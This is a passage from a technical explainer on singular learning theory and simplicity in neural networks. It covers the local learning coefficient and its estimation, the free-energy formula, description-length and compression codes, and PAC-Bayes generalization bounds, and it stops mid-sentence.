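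The loss $a^2b^2$ is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin. On the square where $a$ and $b$ run from −1 to 1, the permitted region is $|ab| \le \delta$ with $\delta = \sqrt\epsilon$. In the positive quarter, every $b$ is allowed while $a \le \delta$, which gives an area of $\delta$. For larger $a$, $b$ can go up to $\delta/a$, which adds $\int_\delta^1 \frac{\delta}{a}\,da = \delta\log\frac1\delta$. The four quarters together have the area

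$$4\sqrt\epsilon\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon\right).$$

The exponent is 1/2 even though there are two weights, and the area also has a logarithmic factor. Because of that factor, tightening the tolerance from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ shrinks the area about 55 times, instead of the 100 times that the exponent alone would give.

Watanabe proved that these examples are typical. For a very broad class of losses, the volume for small $\epsilon$ is approximately

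$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies this formula to the region around a single solution. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. The three losses have $\lambda = 1/2$, $1/4$ and $1/2$, with $m = 1$, $1$ and $2$. Halving an already small tolerance takes about $\lambda$ more bits of precision in the weights. $\lambda$ is always $d/2$ in a regular model but can be much lower in a singular one. When Lau and colleagues drew deep linear networks at random, those with more layers tended to have lower coefficients, even though they had more weights.

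The definition needs a ball around the solution to specify which points count as local. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that enlarging the ball can lower the LLC but never raise it, because the most degenerate of the equally good points inside the ball determines the value.

The objection that rescaling a network changes its flatness also doesn't apply to the LLC. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which alters $c$ but not $\lambda$. For example, in the two-weight network with the loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, the LLC is 1/2 at every minimum, however sharp.

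### The free-energy formula

Bayesian learning starts from a prior density $\varphi(w)$ and multiplies it by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples. The posterior probability of a region $U$ around a solution $w^*$ is proportional to the total inside it. The free energy is minus the logarithm of that total:

$$F_n(U) = -\log\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

A region whose free energy is lower by 1 is $e$ times as probable. Watanabe's formula gives its value for large $n$:

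$$F_n(U) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

The term $nL_n(w^*)$ is the solution's total loss on the training data, and $\lambda\log n$ penalizes complexity. Weights whose average loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum lose most of their probability, so the effective tolerance is $1/n$. The volume of the region within that tolerance is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm contributes $\lambda\log n$. The $\log\log n$ term comes from the logarithm in the volume formula and slightly favors solutions with a higher multiplicity. The remainder stays bounded as $n$ grows and includes the effects of the prior and the constant $c$.

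Levine explains that if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the same coefficient can also be used to estimate a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data from that distribution. The error, measured as a KL divergence, is about $\lambda/n$. With $\lambda = 50$ and $n = 10{,}000$ training examples, it is about 0.005 nats. This estimate applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, not to those of a single trained network, and it doesn't cover new kinds of input.

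### When more data changes the preferred solution

Suppose solution A has an LLC 200 lower than solution B, but B's average loss is 0.1 lower. B's total loss is then lower by $0.1n$, while A pays $200\log n$ less for complexity. Ignoring the smaller terms, the two balance when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\text{difference in LLC}}{\text{difference in loss}} = \frac{200}{0.1} = 2000,$$

which happens at about $n = 19{,}800$. With 10,000 examples, A's free energy is lower by about 840. With 40,000, B's is lower by about 1,880. The change is abrupt, because near the balance every extra 100 examples multiply the odds of B by about 8,000. The remainder could move the switching point a long way in a network with millions of weights, since it only has to stay bounded as $n$ grows, and the bound may be large.

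If the two losses are equal, the odds in favor of the solution with the lower LLC grow in proportion to $n$ raised to the difference in LLC. If the difference is 2, ten times as much data multiplies the odds by 100. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this principle internal model selection.

Watanabe's theorem requires more than equal average loss. Two solutions that make different predictions on the training distribution can have the same expected loss, but their total losses on $n$ examples will typically differ by chance by an amount proportional to $\sqrt n$. This grows faster than $\log n$, so the chance difference would outweigh any difference in complexity. Watanabe's conditions rule this out by requiring all the optimal weights to give the same predictions on the training distribution. Mechanisms that disagree only out of distribution meet this condition, so they are the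 right kind of case for the theorem.

### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Mathematicians can calculate the LLC exactly for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists mixture models, small neural networks and deep linear networks among them, and adds a method for polynomial models with two parameters. Upper bounds exist for three-layer networks, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier bound is sometimes far from the known value.

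For anything larger, researchers estimate the LLC by shaking the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$ and record the loss.
2. Take many small gradient steps on random batches. At each one, add Gaussian noise and pull the weights slightly back towards $w^*$.
3. Discard the early steps, until the loss has stopped rising, and average the loss over the rest.
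4. Subtract the starting loss and multiply by $n\beta$.

Step 2 is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss counts relative to the noise, and in theory it should be $1/\log n$. With 10,000 examples, $n\beta$ is then about 1,086, so an average rise of 0.02 in the loss gives an estimate of about 22.

The procedure works because the noise spreads the weights out until $n\beta$ times the extra loss averages $\lambda$. A direction in which the loss rises like $w^2$ contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$, one in which it rises like $w^4$ contributes 1/4, and a completely flat one contributes nothing.

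Lau and colleagues found that the step size was the most important setting. If it is too small, the weights don't spread far enough and the estimate is too low, while too large a step makes the estimate too high or the calculation diverge. The run also has to be long enough for the loss to level off, and in their experiments they kept only the last tenth of the steps. Estimates can be negative if the noise moves the weights to a point with lower loss than where they started.

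A stronger pull towards $w^*$ prevents that but hides part of the geometry. If $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull and the loss is quadratic with Hessian $H$, a short calculation shows that ideal sampling returns

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(H\left(H + \tfrac{\gamma}{n\beta}I\right)^{-1}\right),$$

which is half the soft rank that Shoham and colleagues use to measure flatness. A direction counts in full only if its curvature is well above $\gamma/n\beta$. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used $\gamma = 300$ and $n\beta = 30$ for language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. In the quadratic approximation, a direction with curvature 10 then contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, and one with curvature 1 contributes less than 0.05. Their estimates were in the hundreds, which they call unrealistic for networks of that size, and the strong pull may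 be part of the reason. (They also found that networks with higher estimates were harder to compress.)

Deep linear networks are the best test of accuracy, because their true coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues' estimates were close to the true values in networks with up to 100 million weights. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used the same kind of network for a harder test, comparing five samplers at points of known but differing degeneracy. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate points. At the step sizes where its average error was near zero, many of its runs diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of settings and more often ranked the networks correctly, though it overestimated the coefficient at less degenerate points. On a small language model,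 it failed visibly when the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate.

Why these samplers work is an open problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that existing guarantees for them assume the gradient doesn't grow too fast far from the solution, and that deep linear networks violate this assumption.

Comparisons between networks are most trustworthy when the architecture, data and sampler settings are the same. When Lau and colleagues compare networks whose true coefficients are unknown, they keep the sampler settings fixed and vary one training setting at a time.

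### Rankings at practical tolerances

A lower exponent guarantees a larger volume only once the tolerance is small enough. Suppose one solution has volume $0.01\,\epsilon^{1/4}$ and another has volume $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The first has the lower LLC, but its volume is larger only when $\epsilon$ is below $10^{-8}$. Its volume is a tenth of the second's at $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ and ten times the second's at $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$. Since the effective tolerance in Bayesian learning is about $1/n$, the solution with the lower LLC becomes more probable only at around 100 million examples.

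The temperature in the estimator also sets a tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues say that the theoretical value $1/\log n$ made sampling unstable in their networks, so researchers often choose another value, which changes the estimate. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe the inverse temperature as controlling resolution. They prove, under certain assumptions, that patterns in the data below a certain strength don't affect the estimate. This explains how estimates can be stable for networks that haven't fully reached a minimum. But if two mechanisms differ mainly in how they handle a rare pattern, the estimate may not reflect the difference.

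Scherlis and Belrose measured local volumes that shrank in proportion to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, as in a regular model, but their method would probably have given that exponent even if the LLC were low. It measures how far the weights can move along straight lines, and almost any line has some component in a steep direction, so the distance along it shrinks like $\sqrt\epsilon$ even if most of the other directions are flat.

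### Whether SGD follows the Bayesian preference

The main objection to using the LLC as a measure of what training prefers is that the free-energy formula describes a posterior distribution, and SGD doesn't sample from one. An example with one weight shows how much the two can differ. The loss $(w+1)^2(w-1)^4$ has two minima with equal loss, at −1 with an LLC of 1/2 and at 1 with an LLC of 1/4. With a uniform prior between −2 and 2, the posterior odds in favor of the second minimum are about 29 to 1 for 10,000 examples and 290 to 1 for 100 million. Gradient descent with small steps goes to −1 if it starts below −1/3 and to 1 if it starts above. When its starting point is drawn from the same uniform distribution, it reaches the second minimum 58% of the time, regardless of the amount of data.

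The LLC can also be equal for two strategies when gradient descent prefers one of them. The corridor's logistic loss has no minimum, so the LLC isn't defined there. If we instead train the network with squared loss to give a score of 6, the loss is $(kw+b-6)^2$, which is zero all along a line. "Move right" and "go to the coin" both lie on this line and have an LLC of 1/2. Gradient descent from zero still ends at "go to the coin" for $k = 2$ and "move right" for $k = 1/2$.

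Defenders of the theory reply that Bayesian learning is an idealized model whose predictions can be tested on SGD. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and an approximate posterior often produce the same functions, which supports this reply, although Peleg and Hein dispute the finding's relevance to networks of practical width. SGD may also favor degenerate solutions without sampling from a posterior, because gradients are weak near these solutions and little pushes training away once it gets there.

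Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 under different settings. Larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images, even when the training loss was close to zero. So SGD's settings influence the LLC, but this doesn't show that SGD reaches the solution with the lowest LLC among those available to it.

More direct evidence comes from Wang and Murfet, who tried to change which mechanism networks learn. They used the bracket task, in which counting the brackets and checking their nesting both fit the training data perfectly. The LLC of a solution depends on the data, so they estimated how much extra weight on each training string would raise the LLC of each solution. The effect differed most between the two solutions for strings that were almost correctly nested or had almost equal numbers of opening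 and closing brackets. When they retrained networks on data adjusted accordingly, the share that learned each rule shifted as predicted. This is the best evidence so far that the LLC is related to which mechanism SGD finds. But changing the data also changes the gradients from the first step, so a lower LLC may not be what caused the shift. Wang and Murfet call the match between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis.

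The theory also predicts that learning moves from simple, poor solutions to complex, better ones. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free-energy formula to agents that learn from rewards, and saw this pattern in the estimated LLC of an agent in a small gridworld. In the theorem, however, the preference changes because the number of examples grows, whereas in such experiments it changes with the number of training steps. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that there is a mature explanation for the Bayesian case but only observations for SGD. Part of the difficulty is that training often slows near saddle points, where the loss can still fall in some direction and where, as Levine notes, the usual definition of the LLC doesn't apply.

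Even a proof that SGD favors a low LLC wouldn't show that it favors simple functions. In response to a criticism by Skalse (2023), Lau and colleagues consider a model with one weight that mixes a simple function $f_1$ with a random lookup table $f_2$:

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x).$$

If the lookup table is the right answer, the best weight is $w = 0$. The output hardly changes near that point, so the squared error grows like $w^{16}$ and the coefficient is 1/16. If the simple function is right, the best weight is $w = 1$ and the coefficient is 1/2. The lookup table is the simpler solution by this measure because the LLC measures complexity relative to a particular architecture. Lau and colleagues find the example contrived and suspect that the two kinds of simplicity may be related in real networks, but they leave the question to future work.

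### Whether the lowest LLC gives a readable mechanism

Levine turns that question into a precise open problem about modular addition. The network has one hidden layer with $H$ neurons and receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is odd. Each neuron looks up one value for $a$ and one for $b$, adds them, squares the sum and multiplies the result by a vector of output weights:

$$f_w(a,b) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} V_j\left(u'_j(a) + u''_j(b)\right)^2.$$

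Training uses squared error on all $p^2$ pairs. If $H$ is at least $2p-1$, the network has exact solutions in which every active neuron uses waves of a single frequency. This is essentially the Fourier mechanism researchers have found in trained networks. The problem is to decide whether every exact solution with the smallest LLC within a fixed ball around one of these solutions must also have this form, ignoring neurons that contribute nothing.

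The smallest nontrivial case has $p = 5$ and nine neurons, so it has 135 weights. Levine suggests either classifying its most degenerate solutions by their symmetries or searching for a counterexample by computer. A proof would connect geometric simplicity to a mechanism people can read off the weights, while a counterexample would show that geometric simplicity doesn't guarantee such a mechanism.

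All the exact solutions give the same answer on every possible pair, so the problem concerns different mechanisms for computing the same function, not different behavior out of distribution. A proof would tell us what SGD learns only if SGD does favor solutions with the lowest LLC.

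## Description length and compressibility: how many bits a solution needs

The LLC describes how many extra bits of precision the weights need as the loss tolerance shrinks. A more direct approach is to count all the bits needed to write a solution down. People who claim that training prefers simple solutions often mean solutions that take few bits, but different ways of counting can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

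### Three lengths for one network

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed general-purpose computer. A sequence of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while almost every sequence of a million coin flips takes about a million bits. No algorithm can compute this length for every object, so researchers find upper bounds by looking for shorter descriptions.

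The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle replaces the set of all programs with a code that people can use in practice. It selects the hypothesis $H$ that minimizes $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$, the bits needed to encode the hypothesis plus those needed to encode the data $D$ once the receiver knows the hypothesis. Encoding a label to which a model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, $L(D \mid H)$ is therefore the total training loss, measured in bits.

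The "description length" of a trained network can mean the length of the shortest program that computes its function, the number of bits needed to store its weights precisely enough, or the number of bits needed to transmit the training labels with its help. Suppose network A has 20 patternless weights of 8 bits each, and network B has 1,000 weights that alternate between +1 and −1. A takes 160 bits to store, and B takes 1,000 at one bit per weight. But a very short program can generate B's weights, while for most choices of A's weights, no program much shorter than 160 bits can compute A's function, provided that different weights give different functions. A is therefore simpler than B by storage but not by program length.

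Suppose each training label takes 0.02 bits on average to encode with A and 0.01 bits with B. Sending the weights and then $N$ labels takes $160 + 0.02N$ bits with A and $1{,}000 + 0.01N$ bits with B. A gives the shorter message when $N$ is below 84,000, and B does when $N$ is above it.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes a function, so it depends only on the function and not on the mechanism. In the corridor, a network that compares positions and a network with 90 stored moves compute the same function, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity. Only the number of bits used to store their weights could distinguish them.

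### Two-part codes

In a *two-part code*, the sender transmits the hypothesis first and the data second. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) describes such a code for a string of $n$ zeros and ones. The sender gives the number of ones, which takes $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, and then encodes the string at $H(\theta)$ bits per symbol, where $\theta$ is the share of ones and $H(\theta) = -\theta\log_2\theta - (1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$. A string of 100 symbols with 10 ones takes 6.7 + 46.9 = 53.6 bits. With 50 ones it takes 106.7 bits, more than the 100 bits needed to send the string directly.

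*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* applies the same accounting to shortcuts. An ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest $L + N \cdot D$, where $L$ is the length of the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples and $D$ is the number of bits the rule wastes on each label. In the paper's test task, a network classifies handwritten digits as below or above five. The digit's color often matches the answer, but how it matches depends on the image's source, which a watermark reveals. A rule based on color alone is short, while one that also uses the watermark predicts best but is long because the network has to memorize many patterns.

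Suppose the rules for color, digit shape and watermark take 20, 500 and 5,000 bits and waste 0.3, 0.05 and 0 bits per label. Color gives the shortest total up to 1,920 examples, shape from there to 90,000, and the watermark after that. As the data grew, the network would first do better on images from a new source and then worse. The paper reports that trained networks went through the same sequence of features as the ideal compressor. If two rules waste the same number of bits per label, as the corridor rules do, the amount of data doesn't affect which gives the shorter total.

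### Bits-back coding and volume

A two-part code specifies one exact setting of the weights even when many others would do as well. *Bits-back coding*, which goes back to Hinton and van Camp (1993), recovers the bits this wastes. Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed on 1,024 possible settings, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and 64 of these fit the labels equally well. The sender also has some other message to send, and proceeds as follows:

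1. Use the first 6 bits of the other message to choose one of the 64 settings.
2. Send the chosen setting, which takes 10 bits, and then the labels.
3. The receiver decodes the labels, works out which 64 settings fit them, sees which one the sender chose, and so recovers the 6 bits.

The weights take only 4 net bits. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) gives the general formula for this net length, the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ is the distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agreed on and $q$ is the distribution from which the sender chooses the weights. As *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) points out, the sender saves bits only if it has other data to send. Otherwise the weights take the full 10 bits.

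A network's symmetries are a good source of such savings. If the order of the 64 neurons in a layer doesn't matter, the sender gets back $\log_2 64!$, or about 296 bits. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) describes a similar method for weight matrices that work equally well after any rotation. The other message determines which rotation the sender uses.

In the example, 4 bits is also $-\log_2(64/1024)$, the negative logarithm of the fraction of settings that fit. Bits-back length therefore measures local volume on a logarithmic scale. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) notes that the total message is shortest when both sides can compute the exact posterior. The message's length is then the free energy of the whole parameter space, so a Bayesian learner's preference for low free energy is a preference for short messages.

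### Compressed size and the LLC

Urdshals and colleagues prove a closely related result for two-part codes. Their code uses a grid of probability distributions, fine enough that every distribution the architecture can represent is within a KL divergence of $\epsilon$ from some grid point. The length of a grid point's code is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space within $\epsilon$ of it, so distributions that take up more of parameter space get shorter codes. A finer grid describes the data better, but its points take more bits to specify. With $n$ examples, the best balance is to make $\epsilon$ proportional to $1/n$.

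If the architecture can represent the true distribution exactly, the whole message is longer than an ideal code based on that distribution by $\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a bounded remainder. These are the same complexity terms as in Watanabe's free-energy formula. With $\lambda = 50$ and 10,000 examples, the first term is 664 bits. For a regular model with 1,000 weights, $\lambda = 500$ and the first term is 6,644 bits.

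They offer a rougher argument for practical compression by *quantization*, which rounds every weight to one of a small number of levels. If a network has $d$ weights and the loss may rise by $\epsilon$, the argument gives about $\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$ bits per weight. It compares the volume of a grid cell with the volume of the low-loss region, without showing that the cell fits inside. For example, with two weights, the loss $w_1^2$ and a tolerance of $2^{-8}$, the formula gives 2 bits per weight. This is the right average, since $w_1$ needs about 4 bits and $w_2$ needs none, but a grid with the same spacing for every weight needs about 4 bits for each.

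Urdshals and colleagues tested the prediction on checkpoints from many points in the training of Pythia language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint, they found the fewest levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more levels, and a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation over the range of checkpoints they included in each fit.

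Other kinds of compression agreed less well:

- **Factorization** replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. Models with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less of it, but the relationship flattened out late in the training of the largest model.
- **Random noise** gave the expected pattern when it was proportional to each weight. Noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated one, perhaps because the weights themselves grow or shrink during training.
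- **Pruning** removed attention heads at random, followed by some retraining. The loss curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

The close fit between the LLC and the required quantization levels is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rise during training. Plotting the required levels against training time gives much the same shape as plotting them against the LLC, so anything else that grows steadily during training might fit about as well. A better test would compare networks with the same loss but different mechanisms.

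### Prequential coding

*Prequential coding* communicates a trained network without sending any weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same inputs. The sender encodes the first labels using the untrained network's predictions. Both sides train on these labels, use the updated network to encode and decode the next ones, and repeat until all the labels are sent. By then the receiver also has the final network, because it has repeated the sender's training.

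Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first 100 take 1 bit each to encode, the next 100 take 0.5, the next 200 take 0.2 and the last 600 take 0.05, for a total of 100 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 220 bits. A network that learns quickly therefore gives a short code even if it has billions of weights. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) compressed the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits to 4,100 bits this way, which is about 2% of their original size and a sixth of the length they got from a code based on an approximate distribution over the weights.

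If the final network could encode all 1,000 labels in 20 bits, the other 200 bits are the *regret*. Every bit of the message encodes a label, so the regret does not directly measure the size of the network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that for networks that fit their data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights. In image classification, the regret also correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. But the code in the theorem gives short descriptions to whatever weights the training procedure is likely to produce. If training always produced the same weights for the given inputs, their description would have length zero, however complicated their mechanism.

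Prequential coding can also compare two rules that both fit the training data. In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained networks on a single example in which 40 copies of one symbol became 40 copies of another. A network could fit this example by counting the input symbols or by always writing 40 symbols. They then measured how many nats it took to send each rule's answers for inputs of other lengths, retraining the network after each answer.

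For an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time, the answers from counting took 0.01 nats to encode and those from memorizing took 97.5. All 100 training runs learned to count. For transformers and convolutional networks the order was reversed, with at most about 11 nats for memorizing and more than 113 for counting. Shortening the training example from 40 symbols to 10 also reversed the order for the LSTM, to 48.7 nats for memorizing and 88.3 for counting, although no run followed either rule perfectly.

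This method ranks rules for a particular learner, as a measure of inductive bias should. But someone has to propose the rules and train the learner on inputs where the rules give different answers. If one block contains all the new answers, the code length is the trained network's loss on them. So the method is closer to a sensitive test of out-of-distribution behavior than to a prediction of it.

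### Requential coding

A prequential code for a language model has to encode the exact training text, including a great deal of randomness that the model never learns. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by letting the model generate its own training data. A "student" is the model they want to compress, and a "teacher", usually a copy that trains on real text, selects what the student trains on. Each step works like this:

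1. The sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate the same list of proposals from the student.
2. The sender picks one, by a rule that makes the selected proposals follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits its position in the list, and both sides train their copy of the student on it.

The receiver never needs the teacher or the real text. The number of bits a step takes is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student. If the student gives two words a probability of 1/2 each and the teacher gives them 3/4 and 1/4, the divergence is 0.19 bits, while sending a word from the teacher's distribution in the ordinary way takes 0.81. When the two models agree, the step needs almost no bits. Each message also has an overhead of a few bits, so one message covers a batch of over 100,000 words or pixels.

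For models with 100 million weights, trained on text or images, requential coding used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The prequential code was longer than the weights themselves stored at 32 bits each. For language models trained on the usual 20 or so tokens per weight, the requential code took around one bit per weight, and this number fell as models grew.

When Qiu and colleagues compared models at the same loss, the larger ones had shorter total codes. This held while the number of weights increased about a hundredfold, and also for groups of up to eight models that average their predictions. Counting weights would have ranked these models in the opposite order. Larger models had shorter codes partly because they learn more from each example. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that another reason is the extra computation the receiver does to decode a larger model,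 and that smaller models might also get shorter codes with more computation.

The code describes the student, which only imitates the teacher. It also records the whole path of training, so its length never decreases, even if the student later forgets something. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length without sending the model, because the time needed to search for suitable proposals grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Guarantees about new data are unaffected, because they only require that the code exists.

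### Whether any code is neutral

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the computer that runs the programs. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so switching computers changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of the simulator. This is the *invariance theorem*, and people often take it to show that Kolmogorov complexity is objective.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that the constant matters. For any particular string, we can choose a computer that makes the difference as large as we like, even though the difference per symbol between two fixed computers vanishes as strings get longer. For example, given a lookup table of 1,000 random bits, we can design a computer that prints the table when it runs the program "1" and runs any of the original programs if we put a 0 in front. The table's complexity falls from about 1,000 bits to 1, while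 the complexity of every other string rises by only one bit.

No code can make every description short, because there are at most $2^k$ descriptions of $k$ bits. A code chosen in advance therefore expresses a preference, but Sterkenburg argues that every computable learning method corresponds to some code, so saying that a method prefers simple hypotheses means nothing until we specify the code. He applies this argument to a 2025 study in which Mingard's group drew random weights for networks that compute logical functions. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its length under a standard file-compression method. Sterkenburg finds this interesting as a particular bias, but sees no reason to treat it as an approximation to a universal preference for simplicity.

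One reply is that the architecture supplies a natural code, like the one in the theorem by Urdshals and colleagues. In the corridor, the volume splits 70:30 when $k = 2$, so under this code specifying "go to the coin" takes $-\log_2 0.705$, or 0.5 bits, and specifying "move right" takes 1.8 bits. When $k = 1/2$, the two lengths swap. In both cases, gradient descent finds the rule with the shorter description.

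This code isn't objective either, since every architecture gives a different one, but using it makes a vague claim testable. "Training prefers short descriptions" now means that training prefers solutions with more volume, which the experiments on volume only partly support. Anyone who argues that a planner has a shorter description than a collection of habits has to show it in this kind of code, where an idea that takes one sentence in English may take many weights.

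### When a short rule holds outside the training domain

Suppose a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits its data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, ask when that rule will also work on other kinds of input. One of their examples is the task of recognizing strings of zeros followed by an equal number of ones. If training covers every string of up to four symbols, the rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits all the data and may well be shorter than a rule that compares the numbers of zeros and ones, but the first rule rejects every longer string of the right form.

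Their main results concern problems that contain subproblems. An ordinary chain-of-thought model generates all its reasoning in one sequence and can attend to all of it. A recursive model opens a separate context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. A rule that fits the training data and depends only on the subproblem stays correct whenever a subproblem from training reappears, regardless of the surrounding problem.

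Conversely, suppose a shortcut rule fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the subproblem. Then it must fail on at least one training subproblem when that subproblem appears alone. If it solved every one alone, applying it that way would give a fitting rule of the same length that reads only the subproblem, which contradicts the assumption.

They tested this with small transformers that evaluate arithmetic expressions. Both kinds of model were almost perfect on calculations no longer than those in training. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit, the recursive model had 99.3% accuracy and the chain-of-thought model 24.5%. In six further experiments, the researchers planted a shortcut in the working, such as an intermediate value that always equaled the final answer. After they broke this link, the chain-of-thought models got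 at most 14.7% of the answers right, and between 70% and 99% of their answers matched the shortcut. The recursive models, which had no access to the shortcut, stayed above 85% accuracy. These experiments show that networks use such shortcuts but don't measure whether the shortcuts had shorter descriptions.

The guarantee also requires someone to know which part of the input is relevant, and it covers only the values of that part that appeared in training. In the corridor, the relevant part is the side the coin is on. Neither "move right" nor "go to the coin" depends on anything else, so neither uses irrelevant information. But the coin was never on the left in training, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case and gives no reason to prefer either rule.

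### What a small compressed size rules out

If a network compresses to a small enough size, that can rule out memorization of random labels. There are fewer than $2^{501}$ descriptions of up to 500 bits, so the chance that any of them reproduces 1,000 random yes-or-no labels is below $2^{-499}$. If a network compresses to 500 bits and still gets all 1,000 training labels right, those labels almost certainly had a pattern.

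Showing that the network uses the pattern is much harder. A full table for addition modulo 59 has 3,481 entries and takes about 20,500 bits to store one by one, but an ideal compressor would replace it with a one-line formula. A network that looks up every answer could therefore still have a tiny compressed size. Quantization can't make this replacement, so the size it gives depends more on how the network works. But quantization can also miss a short description that does exist. Qiu and colleagues point out that a network with billions of weights, trained on only a few examples, must have a short description, because the receiver could repeat the training. Its weights still look complicated, and they can be rounded only so coarsely.

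Compression can also destroy the mechanism of interest. Suppose a mechanism matters for one word in 1,000, and losing it raises the loss on that word by 10 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.01, far below the 0.5 that Urdshals and colleagues allowed. Requential coding has a similar problem, because a student can learn to match its teacher's outputs by a different mechanism. To compare two mechanisms by size, researchers would have to use the same code to compress networks with the same architecture and loss, then check that each compressed network still uses its original mechanism.

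## PAC-Bayes bounds: what simplicity guarantees about new data

The counting argument that rules out memorization of random labels can be extended to limit how many mistakes a compressible network makes on new examples. Such a limit is a *generalization bound*, and the ones that work best for large networks come from PAC-Bayes theory. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

### The bound and its terms

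A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network whose weights we draw at random from some distribution $Q$. Let $\hat e(Q)$ be its average error rate on $n$ training examples and $e(Q)$ its average error rate on new examples from the same source. A theorem that Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, take from earlier work implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

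$$e(Q) \le \hat e(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

- $P$ is the prior, a distribution over weights that we fix before looking at the training data.
- $Q$ is the learned distribution, which may depend on the data in any way. A common choice is a Gaussian around the trained weights.
- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the divergence in nats between the two. It is zero if $Q = P$, in which case the network has learned nothing.
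- $n$ is the number of training examples, which must be independent draws from the source.
- $\delta$ is the chance of an unlucky training set for which the bound fails. For 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$.

With a million examples and 95% confidence, $\log(n/\delta)$ is only 16.8, so the divergence matters far more. If the divergence is 10,000 nats, the error on new data is at most 7.1 percentage points above the training error. If it is 5,000 nats, the margin is 5.0 points. The original theorem gives a tighter bound when the training error is close to zero. With zero training error and a divergence of 10,000 nats, it guarantees an error of at most about 1% on new data.

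The proof is easiest to follow for single networks. Suppose the prior gives network $h$ the probability $P(h)$. If we pick a network without looking at the data, the chance that its training error is at least $t$ below its true error is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The proof in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* chooses a separate $t$ for each network, so that this chance equals $\delta P(h)$. Added up over all networks, the chances come to at most $\delta$. Solving for $t$ gives the margin

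$$t(h) = \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

With probability $1-\delta$, this margin is large enough for every network at once, including whichever one training produces. Networks with higher prior probability get smaller margins.

### How flatness and compression lower the divergence

Flatness enters through the width of $Q$. Suppose the prior for a weight is a Gaussian with mean $w_0$ and variance $\lambda$, and the learned distribution is a Gaussian with mean $w$ and variance $s$. That weight then adds

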